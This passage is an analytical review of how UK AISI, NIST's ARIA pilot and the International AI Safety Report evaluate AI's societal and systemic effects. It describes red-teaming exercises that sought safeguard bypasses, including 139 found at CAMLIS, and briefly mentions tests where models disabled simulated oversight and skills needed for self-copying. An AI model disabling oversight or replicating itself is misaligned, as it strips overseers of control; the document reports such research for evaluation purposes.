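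This argument is strong for a team of a few dozen. A university can run a trial of medical chatbots, but it cannot check a model's advice on weapons against classified information. The argument is a weaker reason to leave out studies of use altogether, because only the government can let testers into a ministry where officials are trying out Red Box. Avoiding duplication also assumes that someone else is doing the work, and in 2023 Weidinger and colleagues had found few evaluations of any kind that covered more than a model's capabilities.

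### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

UK AISI's first large step towards studying AI where it is used was to fund outside research. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, it announced grants for research on "systemic AI safety", by which it meant the broader societal risks of deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". When applications opened, it cited Weidinger and colleagues' three-layer proposal among its references. In the example it gave, cyberattacks, a capability test can show whether a model would help an attacker, while systemic research examines how vulnerable a country's infrastructure is to the attack and how to protect it.

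The first phase aimed to gain an initial understanding of the risks in key sectors, build a research community, and find promising remedies for later phases to develop. More than 300 teams applied. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, over 150 outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications, an expert panel assessed them, and the institute chose 20. Each could receive up to £200,000 for work over the following year, so the grants totalled at most £4 million.

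The table sorts the 20 projects by what they mainly study. The sorting is this reference's own, based on project titles and the institute's short descriptions.

| Main object of study | Projects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Models, AI agents or the software around them | 7 | Agents that operate a computer; agents in games; cooperation among generative agents; agents in telecoms networks; agents that check information; how AI should make hard choices; confidential processing of data by AI |
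| Places of use, or the people and institutions affected | 9 | The public sector; clinical care; courts; high-hazard industry; workplaces; the skills of people who work with AI-controlled machinery; wearable devices; disinformation during security incidents; ways of investigating AI incidents |
| Both, or unclear | 4 | Investment guidance; artificial training data for self-driving vehicles; working out where a photo was taken; accountability in "AI navigation" |

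Some cases are debatable, such as the telecoms project, which could move to the last row. Even then, places of use would remain the largest group, a considerable change from the institute's own 2024 tests. Several of the seven projects in the first row are "systemic" in a different sense, since they study how AI agents affect one another, possibly with no people involved.

A project about a place where AI is used does not necessarily test anything there. Teaching trade union members about AI risks, which the institute lists among the funded work, may be valuable without measuring any product. The project on high-hazard industry has an unusual advantage because one of its two partners is the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, which can act on what it learns. The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for this kind of partnership.

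### A new name and a narrower remit

Before the institute announced the 20 projects, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. A new team would work with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

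Kyle maintained in the same release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) told members that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". The founding paper contradicts this. In 2023, DSIT had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the institute's first subjects for evaluation, and the institute had gone on to develop the test of career advice. The renaming made official a shift away from bias that had begun well before it. The tests published in May 2024 did not cover bias, and by October 2024 the institute's summary of its societal work gave manipulation and unsafe advice as its examples.

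Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination", and through work on AI assurance. Neither the letter nor the statement mentions anyone testing unreleased models for bias, which UK AISI had been unusually well placed to do. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms (*Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

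### The societal teams after the renaming

UK AISI continued its research on society after the renaming. *Our Research Agenda* set out six kinds of risk, including Criminal Misuse, Societal Resilience and Human Influence. The institute said it chose them for their potential to cause severe, widespread harm or to threaten national security. Mass manipulation fits those criteria more readily than a chatbot that steers poorer teenagers away from diplomacy.

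The Human Influence team studies whether AI can manipulate or deceive people, and whether people form one-sided emotional bonds with it. It mostly runs laboratory studies with human participants. In one, a player acting as a detective chats with another player, who may have been told to lie, and tries to work out that player's gender. A person or a chatbot can play either role, so the researchers can compare how well each deceives or detects deception.

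UK AISI described Societal Resilience as "a new research activity for 2025". The team was to track how businesses and individuals use AI, partly through interviews, case studies and field observation. In *Navigating the uncharted*, the institute gave the team four priorities: overreliance on AI in critical decisions, emotional dependence, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The institute now argued, much as critics had in 2024, that government has "a unique role to play" in such research because it might not happen otherwise.

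With these teams, the institute planned more research on people and the settings where they use AI than it had shown in early 2024, when its main example of societal work had no human participants. When it was renamed, the institute narrowed its list of harms but did not go back to testing models in isolation.

In June 2026, the institute was recruiting for a Societal Impacts team, returning to the term DSIT had used in 2023. UK AISI's job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, lists crime, damage to trust in information, harm to psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering (manipulating people for harmful ends), but not discrimination, which was part of the original remit. The institute's website still named Human Influence and Societal Resilience as research areas that month. It is unclear from the advertisement whether the team had absorbed them.

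The size of this work is also unclear. In June 2026, UK AISI reported £66 million in funding a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million in grants, but gave no figures by team. At that rate, the grants to the 20 systemic safety projects would have come to about 6% of one year's funding. Applicants for the advertised job had to be able to write scalable Python code, while a specialism in social science was one of several desirable extras. This falls short of the posts that Oduro and Kneese had asked for, though the job would involve building experiments with human participants, and an engineering job is a poor guide to the whole team.

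## 2024–2025: NIST tests people using AI in the ARIA pilot

In May 2024, while the new safety institutes were concentrating on misuse, NIST's AI Innovation Lab announced Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme about the ordinary use of AI. It was NIST's most direct attempt to turn the sociotechnical idea into a test. ARIA would "consider AI beyond the model", according to the announcement quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology trade publication. Reva Schwartz, first author of NIST's 2022 publication on bias, led the programme.

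In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) explained why NIST thought the program was needed. An AI output causes harm only if someone sees it, makes sense of it and acts on it, and the action has an effect. Benchmarks measure only the output. Many organisations record what happens afterwards, but they seldom release the records for research. NIST therefore decided to produce its own data by giving people tasks to do with AI applications, then studying both the conversations and the users' reactions.

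### Three levels of testing and three stand-in tasks

*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) required every application to go through three levels of testing. At the first level, called model testing, a script sends the application fixed prompts to check that it works as its developer claims. NIST kept this model-centric level brief because it assumed developers had already tested their products thoroughly. At the second, red teamers try to make the application break its rules. At the third, field testers use it for an everyday task and then fill in a questionnaire. By putting the same application through all three levels, NIST hoped to connect what a system can do with how it fails and what then happens to its users.

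The pilot had three tasks, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk.

| Task | Risk it stands for | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers: discuss a series without giving away the plot | Easier access to private data, intellectual property or dangerous material | Revealing who dies; refusing to name the theme song |
| Meal Planner: suggest food that fits the user's needs | A system that serves some groups of users worse than others | A recipe with nuts for someone with a nut allergy |
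| Pathfinder: help plan a trip | False information stated with confidence | A train from San Diego to Honolulu |

The theme song is in the table because NIST counted two kinds of failure, or "guardrail violation", which were releasing something prohibited and withholding something permitted. A chatbot that refused to discuss television at all would get full marks on a test that checked only for spoilers, but it would fail in ARIA.

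The pilot's final report lists only 16 prompts in the script for model testing, across all three tasks (NIST, 2025). One is a request for the plot of the sitcom *Friends* without spoilers beyond a certain episode in the fourth season, and the next is a question about the love interests of Chandler, a main character. Chandler begins an important relationship soon after that episode, so a complete answer would include a spoiler. The eight prompts for the Meal Planner are all about a Fourth of July barbecue, with complications such as a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a budget of $50.

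NIST chose trivial subjects because it did not want to use real personal data and could not reasonably ask volunteers to extract instructions for a weapon. In the pilot plan, Schwartz and colleagues argued that a substitute subject removes the sensitive content but preserves the behaviour around it, such as how people try to get information that a system is supposed to protect. NIST had used this approach for decades. Since 1996, for example, it has tested speaker-recognition software on recordings of telephone conversations, and the results have helped developers of voice access to bank accounts.

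Generalising from one phone call to another is a much smaller step, however, than generalising from plot twists to medical records. Developers train their models at length to refuse dangerous requests, while a ban on spoilers may be only an instruction added for the test. An application could therefore reveal spoilers but withhold dangerous information about weapons, or the reverse. NIST planned to examine the validity of the stand-ins in each round of ARIA. The obvious check would be to test the same applications on a stand-in and on a safe sample of the real risk, and see whether the same ones fail. The pilot could not make this comparison because all three of its tasks were stand-ins.

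### How a conversation became data

Each field tester began with a session on any topic they chose. For the Meal Planner, NIST then asked them to imagine planning a meal around their own diet or preferences, and to keep messaging the application until they had what they needed. All the applications had the same interface, so testers did not know whose product they were using.

In the questionnaire, testers said whether the information seemed helpful, accurate and complete, and whether any of it had conflicted with their diet. They also said whether they trusted the application and how likely they were to cook the meal. Red teamers answered a separate questionnaire about, for example, how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked.

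Trained annotators then read the conversations. NIST did not tell them whether a conversation came from a script, a red teamer or a field tester, though an attack was often easy to recognise. They used reference material, such as facts about the series being discussed, to decide whether the application had violated a guardrail. They had to judge only the text, without speculating about what the user thought or intended.

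NIST could compare the annotators' judgments with the users' answers to look for problems that users had not noticed. In the pilot plan, Schwartz and colleagues called this the "exposure-perception gap". It matters because a traveller who doesn't notice a false train time won't look up the right one and may miss the train. A scripted test cannot measure the gap because it has no users.

### The pilot in numbers

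*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, the pilot's final report (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), states that five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST had planned to recruit the field testers from volunteers in the federal government. It opened the online red teaming to any adult living in the United States and ran it with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. Its co-authors include Schwartz, who had left NIST by then, and Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence.

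Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations, and 964 of the annotations dealt with guardrail violations. Before calibration, the annotators had answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times. They could not tell in 111 cases, and in another 223 they gave no verdict because of their answer to an earlier question. More than a third of the annotations on guardrail violations were therefore inconclusive, even though the question could be as simple as whether a chatbot had spoiled a television series. Annotators would probably have more difficulty with harms that are harder to define, such as manipulation.

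Under ARIA's design, annotators discuss difficult cases and try to settle their disagreements by consensus. After this calibration, NIST reports 49 violations and 218 non-violations, so 18% of the verdicts were violations, down from 29% of all "yes" and "no" answers before it. The drop may reflect which conversations received calibrated verdicts rather than annotators changing their minds. Those verdicts cover at most 267 of the 508 conversations, which may not be typical of the rest.

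The 18% also combines results from people planning dinner with results from people trying hard to cause a failure, so it is not the rate at which these applications fail their users. Each violation counts equally, whether it is a spoiled ending or a recipe that could send someone to hospital. A buyer would want the field testing rate for each application and some idea of how serious the failures were.

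### From answers to a score

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It defined contextual robustness as an application's ability to keep working across different real-world settings and user expectations. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe how well an AI system performs. CoRIx is therefore structured as a tree. The individual answers are at the bottom, and each branch point summarises what is below it, so a reader can trace a high score back to the questions that caused it.

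*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculation for three of the applications. The calculation first converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more risk, and then works upwards in four steps.

1. Combine all the answers to one question. This is normally the mean, but for field testers' answers it is the median, the value in the middle when the answers are put in order.
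2. Combine the questions into one score for annotators and one for users, again with the mean, or the median for field testers.
3. Average the annotators' score and the users' score to get a result for each level of testing. Model testing has no users, so there the annotators' score stands alone.
4. Take the highest of the three results as the overall score.

Application B, a television chatbot built on an open-source model, is an example. In field testing, the annotators' scores on seven questions average 3.58. The field testers' scores on five questions are 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0, with a median of 5.00. Averaging 3.58 and 5.00 gives a field testing score of 4.29. This is higher than the scores for red teaming (3.55) and model testing (2.29), so it becomes the overall score. The same calculation reproduces the published scores of the other two applications, apart from small rounding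 differences.

| Score from 0 to 10 (higher means more risk) | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall: the highest of the three | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming, five shared questions only | 3.04 | 3.74 | 3.41 |
| Field testing, five shared questions only | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

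In its December 2024 design document, NIST had already proposed using the highest result. The rule prevents a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another. If NIST had averaged the three levels instead, Application C would have scored 4.16, and its poor result in model testing would have been much less visible.

The rule also tends to exaggerate the risk, because when all three results are uncertain, the highest is more likely than the others to be too high by chance. The smallest sample can also determine the overall score. Application C's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, which used a script of eight prompts about one barbecue. ARIA was meant to look beyond scripts, but this application's overall score doesn't reflect anything its human testers did or thought.

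Greenberg and colleagues note that Application C's high scores come from small samples and offer three possible explanations for the gap between model testing and the field testers' opinions. Users may have missed faults that annotators caught. The application may perform poorly on isolated, automated prompts. Or the script may have poorly imitated how people plan meals. The first explanation is the worrying one, because a person with an allergy could trust a bad recipe. The third would mean that the application was better than its score and that NIST needed a better script. The published scores are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

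### What field testing added

Application B's results seem to be the best argument for field testing, because it scored worst when people used it normally. A developer who ran only the script would have seen a score of 2.29 and might have been satisfied.

But much of the difference arises because NIST asked different questions at each level. Annotators answered only five questions at all three levels, including whether the application worked as claimed and whether it had violated a guardrail. The last two rows of the table use only these five. In those rows, Application B scores 2.88 in field testing and 3.74 in red teaming, so it did worse under attack than in normal use, as one would expect. The other two applications also did worse under attack.

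Application B's high field score therefore comes mainly from the questionnaire, but it also depends on the use of a median. The field testers' five scores have a median of 5.00 and a mean of 3.33. Using the mean in the second step lowers the field testing result to 3.46, just below red teaming, and the overall score from 4.29 to 3.55. Both methods are reasonable, so a finding that depends on which one is used is weak evidence that field testing uncovers more risk.

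The questionnaire still provided information that the script could not. The typical field tester rated Application B in the middle of the scale for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, and strongly disagreed that it had revealed any spoilers. A filter that withholds too much would produce this pattern. If that is the explanation, the developer has learned that the protection against spoilers works but makes the application less useful, which is worth knowing before people switch to one with weaker protection.

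Annotators found some guardrail violations in the field tests of Application B, for which they gave it a score of 3.26. Testers may have missed spoilers if they had never seen the series. However, the annotators' score also covers harmless information that the application withheld, while the testers' questionnaire covered only spoilers. We therefore cannot use the two numbers to determine the size of the exposure-perception gap. NIST could have measured it by asking annotators and testers the same question about each conversation. It intends to align the two sets of questions more closely in future.

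The medians can also hide bad experiences reported by a minority of testers, which matters more in a safety test than in a customer survey. Suppose 19 people try a meal planner, and nine strongly agree that it gave them information that conflicted with their diet while the other ten strongly disagree. The median answer is "strongly disagree", so the application gets a perfect score on that question. NIST keeps a bad result for a whole level of testing from disappearing into an average, but the medians at the bottom of the tree can hide the experience of almost half the field testers. It would be better to report separately how many people said they were harmed.

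Some of the annotators' figures also look doubtful. In field testing, the scores for low-value information were 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42, although the three applications did completely different tasks. In red teaming, all three scored 4.69. Such close agreement probably reflects how NIST processed a small number of ratings more than the quality of the applications. Annotators made only 65 annotations in the whole category that includes this question. They were also supposed to use that category only for conversations in which they had found a guardrail violation. If they did, the score describes only those conversations, yet it raises the field testing result of every application.

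### Links in the chain that the pilot did not reach

The pilot recorded outputs, showed whether people came across a problem, and asked whether they noticed it. Its only evidence about the next link, action, came from questions about intentions. A participant's statement that they would probably cook a meal is weak evidence that they will, especially when the pilot has just asked them to invent a reason for planning it.

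Even these answers did not count towards the published scores. NIST scored only one characteristic, validity and reliability, and decided after the testing which questions were relevant to it. It chose five of the 13 questions in the field testers' questionnaire and left out those on trust, reliance and future behaviour. The omitted questions may well fit other characteristics better. But choosing questions after collecting the data gives researchers more freedom to influence the result, even unintentionally, and NIST plans to choose them at the design stage in future.

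The original design also had scores for safety, fairness and accessibility. Their absence matters most for the Meal Planner, which was meant to represent the risk that a system serves some groups worse than others, but which NIST scored on whether it worked. The example trees drew on only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and 19 people are too few to compare groups such as users with and without dietary restrictions across several applications.

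NIST had expected thousands of field testers once ARIA was fully operational. Federal employees who volunteer for an AI study are also unlikely to represent the public. They probably include few people who struggle with written English, for example, and these users may find it harder to spot a misleading answer.

Everyone in the field tests used an AI application, so there was no control group of people planning meals or trips in their usual way. Bean and colleagues had one in their study of medical chatbots, and NIST itself had recommended randomised experiments, where possible, in its Generative AI Profile. Even in a small pilot, NIST could have asked half the volunteers to plan the same trip with a search engine.

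The tests could not detect slow effects either, because developers had to make their applications forget each user at the end of a session. This kept conditions equal for all testers, but it excluded the kind of harm that Schwartz and colleagues had described in the design document, where an AI assistant seems helpful at first and gradually weakens its users' ability to make decisions. Schwartz and colleagues left wider effects, such as those on the workforce, for a later stage that would depend on resources. Of the three layers that Weidinger and colleagues proposed, ARIA tested capability and human interaction but not systemic impact.

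Greenberg and colleagues warn against using the pilot to rank models, because the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty, and they leave formal validation of CoRIx to future work. Ranking the three published examples would make little sense anyway. Application A planned trips and Application C planned meals, so their scores of 2.88 and 6.30 don't show whether Application C is worse or had a harder task.

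One purpose of a pilot is to expose such problems, so judging this one as a finished test would be unfair. It reaches the level of test method on the five-level scale of adoption, because NIST wrote a protocol, recruited people, gave them a task and published results. That is considerably more than the voluntary framework had required of anyone. NIST also published its prompts, instructions and questionnaires, so another institution could repeat the pilot with better samples.

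NIST stated from the start that ARIA was not for oversight or certification, and its policy is not to set thresholds for its evaluations. It also identified the three published examples by letters instead of product names. The developers could have used the results to improve their applications, but a government department could not have used them to choose a chatbot.

The results were also published late, which further reduced their value. NIST had planned to discuss them at a workshop in February 2025 and to start the first full evaluation that spring. The final report came out on 13 November 2025, about a year after the tests. NIST followed it with a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026.

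### The exercise that NIST did not publish

In a second test that grew out of the pilot, red teamers met from 24 to 26 October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. The organisers selected them from the 30 highest scorers in the online round, according to Kennedy and colleagues. Four model owners had submitted systems, mostly for office work. One generated video from text, and another answered questions about a set of documents.

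Participants attacked the systems in six categories of risk and judged how useful NIST's Generative AI Profile was as a guide for doing so. The second task is unusual, because the organizations that publish official frameworks seldom watch people use their long lists of risks to test a product. A red teamer soon discovers whether a category is defined clearly enough to establish what counts as a successful attack. If it isn't, two teams can test the same product without error and still report different results.

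The red teamers found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 Wired investigation. The participants wrote a report on the exercise, but NIST never released it. One participant confirmed this in *unofficial publication* (2025), a post on a Williams College website, and noted that it was January 2025 at the time, the month President Trump took office.

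The Decoder reports that the reason was political pressure. This is plausible, since the new administration had a very different policy on AI, but the date alone does not prove it. NIST published the main ARIA report under the same administration ten months later, so it was not suppressing everything connected with the programme. Ordinary delay is a less convincing explanation, because the unpublished report was finished in early 2025 and still had not appeared in August. The main report was also unpublished in August, but it was still being prepared and did eventually appear.

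Whatever the reason, the public lost both a list of flaws and the participants' assessment of the Generative AI Profile. Developers change their systems often, so many of the 139 attacks would have stopped working within months. The assessment would have stayed useful for longer, because companies were using the profile to plan their own tests. Kennedy and colleagues later described how the exercise worked, but their paper includes neither the vulnerabilities nor the assessment. They refer to NIST only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

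The same paper describes a similar exercise that Humane Intelligence ran with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in late 2024. Participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for cultural bias in AI systems in their own languages. Kennedy and colleagues, who include staff of both organisations, write that the exercise produced data for new benchmarks and identified areas for further work, which Singapore's government was pursuing. They name no specific decision based on the results.

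## 2024–2026: How the International AI Safety Report treats systemic risk

NIST's ARIA pilot did not cover AI's wider effects on society, such as those on the workforce. The International AI Safety Report puts these effects in a separate category, systemic risks. The report reviews published research and includes no tests of its own, so it is a guide to the amount and kind of evidence on these risks.

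The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the report in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 3 February 2026, in time to inform a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). In a notice on Bengio's website, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) give 29 as the number of nominating countries. The United States, whose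 earlier panel member came from the Department of Commerce, is no longer among them.

Britain's DSIT publishes the report, and UK AISI runs its secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. But the writers have full discretion over the content, and in 2026 the government nominees gave only technical feedback. The report makes no policy recommendations, so by itself it cannot go above the wording level on the five-level scale of adoption. It can still influence testing if a reader funds a study or writes a rule because of it.

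### From six systemic risks to two

Both full editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In January 2025, Bengio described systemic risks as broader risks that come with widespread deployment, beyond those that the capabilities of individual models pose directly. There were six:

- **Labour market:** many people could lose their current jobs to automation.
- **Global research divide:** most countries could come to depend on the few that develop general-purpose AI.
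- **Market concentration and single points of failure:** hospitals or banks that rely on the same few systems could all fail at once.
- **Environment:** AI uses growing amounts of energy, water and raw materials.
- **Privacy:** systems can leak sensitive information, and people can use them to infer it.
- **Copyright:** developers train models on creative works, often without clear legal permission.

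These six risks have little in common. A tester who prompts a model can discover that it repeats someone's medical details from its training data, but not that half a country's banks depend on it.

Two shorter "key updates" in late 2025 concentrated on other subjects. According to the November update, *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the earlier one covered progress in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, as well as biological risks, cyberattacks and the difficulty of overseeing advanced models. The November update is about safeguards. It says technical safeguards aim to prevent misuse and malfunctions, and describes them as layers, so that one can catch what another misses. It leaves the outermost layer, society's ability to resist and recover from harm, to the 2026 report.

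The 2026 report defines systemic risk in two ways. In the introduction, Bengio and colleagues define it by scale, as risk from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy". In the glossary, they define it by cause, as risk that arises from changes AI makes to how people behave, how organisations work or how society is structured, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". If the doctors at one hospital forget how to read scans without AI, that meets the glossary definition, but the problem would have to spread much further to meet the one in the introduction. They also note that the EU AI Act uses the term in another sense.

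The report's list of systemic risks shrank from six in 2025 to two in 2026, and only labour market risks are on both lists. The other 2026 risk, to human autonomy, had no section of its own in 2025.

| Risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market | Systemic | Systemic |
| Human autonomy | No separate section | Systemic |
| Global research divide | Systemic | No separate section; traces in passages on development costs and inequality between countries |
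| Market concentration and single points of failure | Systemic | Single points of failure moved to the chapter on risk management, as a challenge for institutions |
| Environment | Systemic | Outside the scope |
| Privacy | Systemic | Outside the scope; an AI agent that exposes a private image is an example of unreliability |
| Copyright | Systemic | Outside the scope; a brief mention where developers keep training data secret |
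| Bias | Malfunction | Outside the scope; biased medical information is an example under "hallucination" |

In his foreword, Bengio says the team narrowed the scope "following extensive consultation" to emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects dropped since the 2025 report. Bengio and colleagues wanted to complement other assessments of AI's broader effects, including the work of a new UN scientific panel. They also argue that policymakers face the hardest choices where scientific understanding is most limited.

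Avoiding duplication is reasonable, provided that the UN panel does cover these subjects. The focus on the frontier is a less convincing reason for the selection. People in aviation trusted automated systems too much long before chatbots existed, and someone can become dependent on a companion app that doesn't run on the most capable model available. Energy use is excluded, even though it has grown with the computing power that developers spend on their most advanced models. The argument from thin evidence fits the selection better, since researchers know much less about how chatbots affect people's judgment than about whether models leak data.

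### Jobs: little change overall, fewer openings for beginners

In the labour section, Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The estimate measures exposure and does not forecast unemployment, because an exposed worker might lose the job, do it faster or notice little difference.

In December 2024, 30% of US workers used general-purpose AI, and by the middle of the next year 46% did. On a different measure, reported use by industry ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. Most experiments in real workplaces found productivity gains of 15% to 30%, while controlled studies usually found 20% to 60%. The effect on jobs is uncertain even when gains are large. A translation agency whose staff work a third faster may take on more work, or keep the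 same clients and employ fewer translators.

National studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and total employment. The researchers compared occupations according to their exposure to AI or their use of it. Other studies found effects in narrower groups:

- Four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen 2%, and writers' monthly earnings had fallen 5.2%.
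- In freelance work, demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell sharply, while demand for machine learning programming rose 24%.
- In the most exposed US occupations, employment of younger workers fell after late 2022, while employment of older workers held steady or grew.
- In Britain, firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

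These results can all be true at once. Beginners are a small part of the workforce, so a sharp fall in their hiring may hardly change total national employment, especially if experienced workers keep their jobs. The contrast between younger and older workers is also better evidence than a fall in employment alone, because a slump across a whole occupation would normally affect both groups. Still, employers often cut junior recruitment first in hard times, and the dates alone cannot rule out that explanation.

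A bigger weakness is that most of these studies do not measure actual AI use. Researchers estimate which occupations AI could affect and compare their employment figures, because data on use by occupation is scarce, particularly outside the United States. An accounting firm that has banned chatbots still counts as exposed to AI. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that researchers know little about which new jobs AI is creating. Their review also covers only evidence from before December 2025, when the oldest of these effects had been visible for about three years.

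The effect on workers also depends on which tasks within a job AI takes over. According to one study in the report, automating the more expert tasks lets less skilled people do the job, which tends to raise employment and lower wages, while automating the easier tasks tends to lower employment and raise wages. If a benchmark shows that a model can perform 40% of an accountant's tasks, predicting the effect on accountants also requires knowing whether those are the more expert tasks or the easier ones.

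### Autonomy: doctors, annotators and companions

Bengio and colleagues describe autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. This requires beliefs that are one's own, the freedom to act, and enough skill and understanding to set and pursue such goals. Their section on autonomy covers several kinds of harm that can weaken these conditions.

| Possible harm | Evidence cited | Result |
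|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Clinicians before and after three months with AI support | Their ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% |
| Weaker critical thinking | 666 people who rated their own habits | Heavier users of AI tools gave themselves lower scores |
| Automation bias, or excessive trust in automated output | Randomised experiment with 2,784 people on a labelling task | People corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort |
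| Influence on opinions | Experiment with 1,506 people who wrote with AI suggestions | Their views moved 13 percentage points towards the AI's; fewer than 30% noticed its slant |
| Emotional dependence | OpenAI's data on ChatGPT | About 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment |

The clinical result is the most striking, because the participants were professionals and the skill can save lives. But a comparison over time makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, such as a different mix of patients. Tumour-detection software is also usually specialised, whereas the report is about general-purpose AI. The same loss of practice could plausibly affect a lawyer who drafts everything with a chatbot, though someone would have to test that.

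The link between AI use and poorer critical thinking is much weaker evidence that AI causes harm. People who already dislike checking arguments may use AI more, and those who rate their own critical thinking low may be modest. Bengio and colleagues call this research "nascent" and want further studies to support it.

The labelling experiment gives stronger evidence of cause. It also suggests making corrections easier, which no change to the model would do. If a hospital's software needs one click to accept a diagnosis and six to change it, doctors will probably let more mistakes through, however accurate the model. People in the experiment who had a favourable view of AI also made fewer corrections, but researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so that result could have other explanations.

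The evidence on AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional relationships with users, is mixed. Some studies associate heavy use with more loneliness and less contact with other people, others find that chatbots relieve loneliness, and one finds no measurable effect on dependence or social health. In a survey of 404 regular users, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity. Lonely people may well seek out companions, so a survey taken at a single moment cannot show how the app has affected them. A trial that gave companions to a random half of volunteers and followed everyone for a year would be more informative.

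At the 700 million weekly users that the report gives for ChatGPT, 0.15% is about a million people. OpenAI also found signs of acute mental health crises, such as psychosis or mania, in about 0.07% of weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people. These figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the crises, because some share of any population this large will be seriously ill in a given week. The report finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness. To test for an effect, researchers need the rate among similar people who don't use ChatGPT and access to the conversations, which the companies control.

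### Evidence and safeguards in the three categories

The writers had different kinds of evidence to draw on for each category, and the evidence has different gaps.

| Category in 2026 | Typical evidence | What remains uncertain | Safeguards discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Benchmarks, hacking competitions, uplift studies, persuasion experiments, incident records | How much AI adds to harm in the real world | Training models to refuse, filters, closing accounts, screening orders for synthetic DNA |
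| Malfunctions | Benchmarks, laboratory tests of models, documented failures | How often failures occur in use, and whether laboratory behaviour carries over | Adversarial training, looking up facts in outside sources, monitoring, trials in closed environments |
| Systemic risks | Employment data, surveys, experiments with users, company usage data | Whether AI caused the change, and whether it will last | Retraining, slower deployment, education about AI, checks for overreliance |

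For malicious use, there is often strong evidence of what a model can do but weak evidence of its real-world effects. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In another study, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Yet Bengio and colleagues could not establish whether AI had increased the overall number or severity of cyberattacks, because better detection could also explain a rise in reports. Earlier uplift studies on biological weapons found little or no effect, but they were small and tested weaker models. A newer study found that AI gave substantial help with harmless stand-in tasks.

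Labour researchers have the opposite problem. They start with an effect on people, such as fewer junior hires, and have to trace it back to AI, but can seldom trace it to a particular model. A developer that wants to know whether its next product will put translators out of work gets little help from either kind of research, because benchmarks measure only outputs and employment figures arrive years later.

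The report also draws on studies of people when it covers risks other than systemic ones. Some of its largest experiments concern manipulation, which the report classifies as malicious use. In one, with 76,977 participants, conversations with AI on policy issues changed people's stated views by about 12 percentage points. The evidence on malfunctions focuses more on models alone, and includes a benchmark of factual recall, tests in which models disabled simulated oversight, and UK AISI's tests of skills a model would need to copy itself. But it also includes court filings in which lawyers cited cases that a chatbot had invented.

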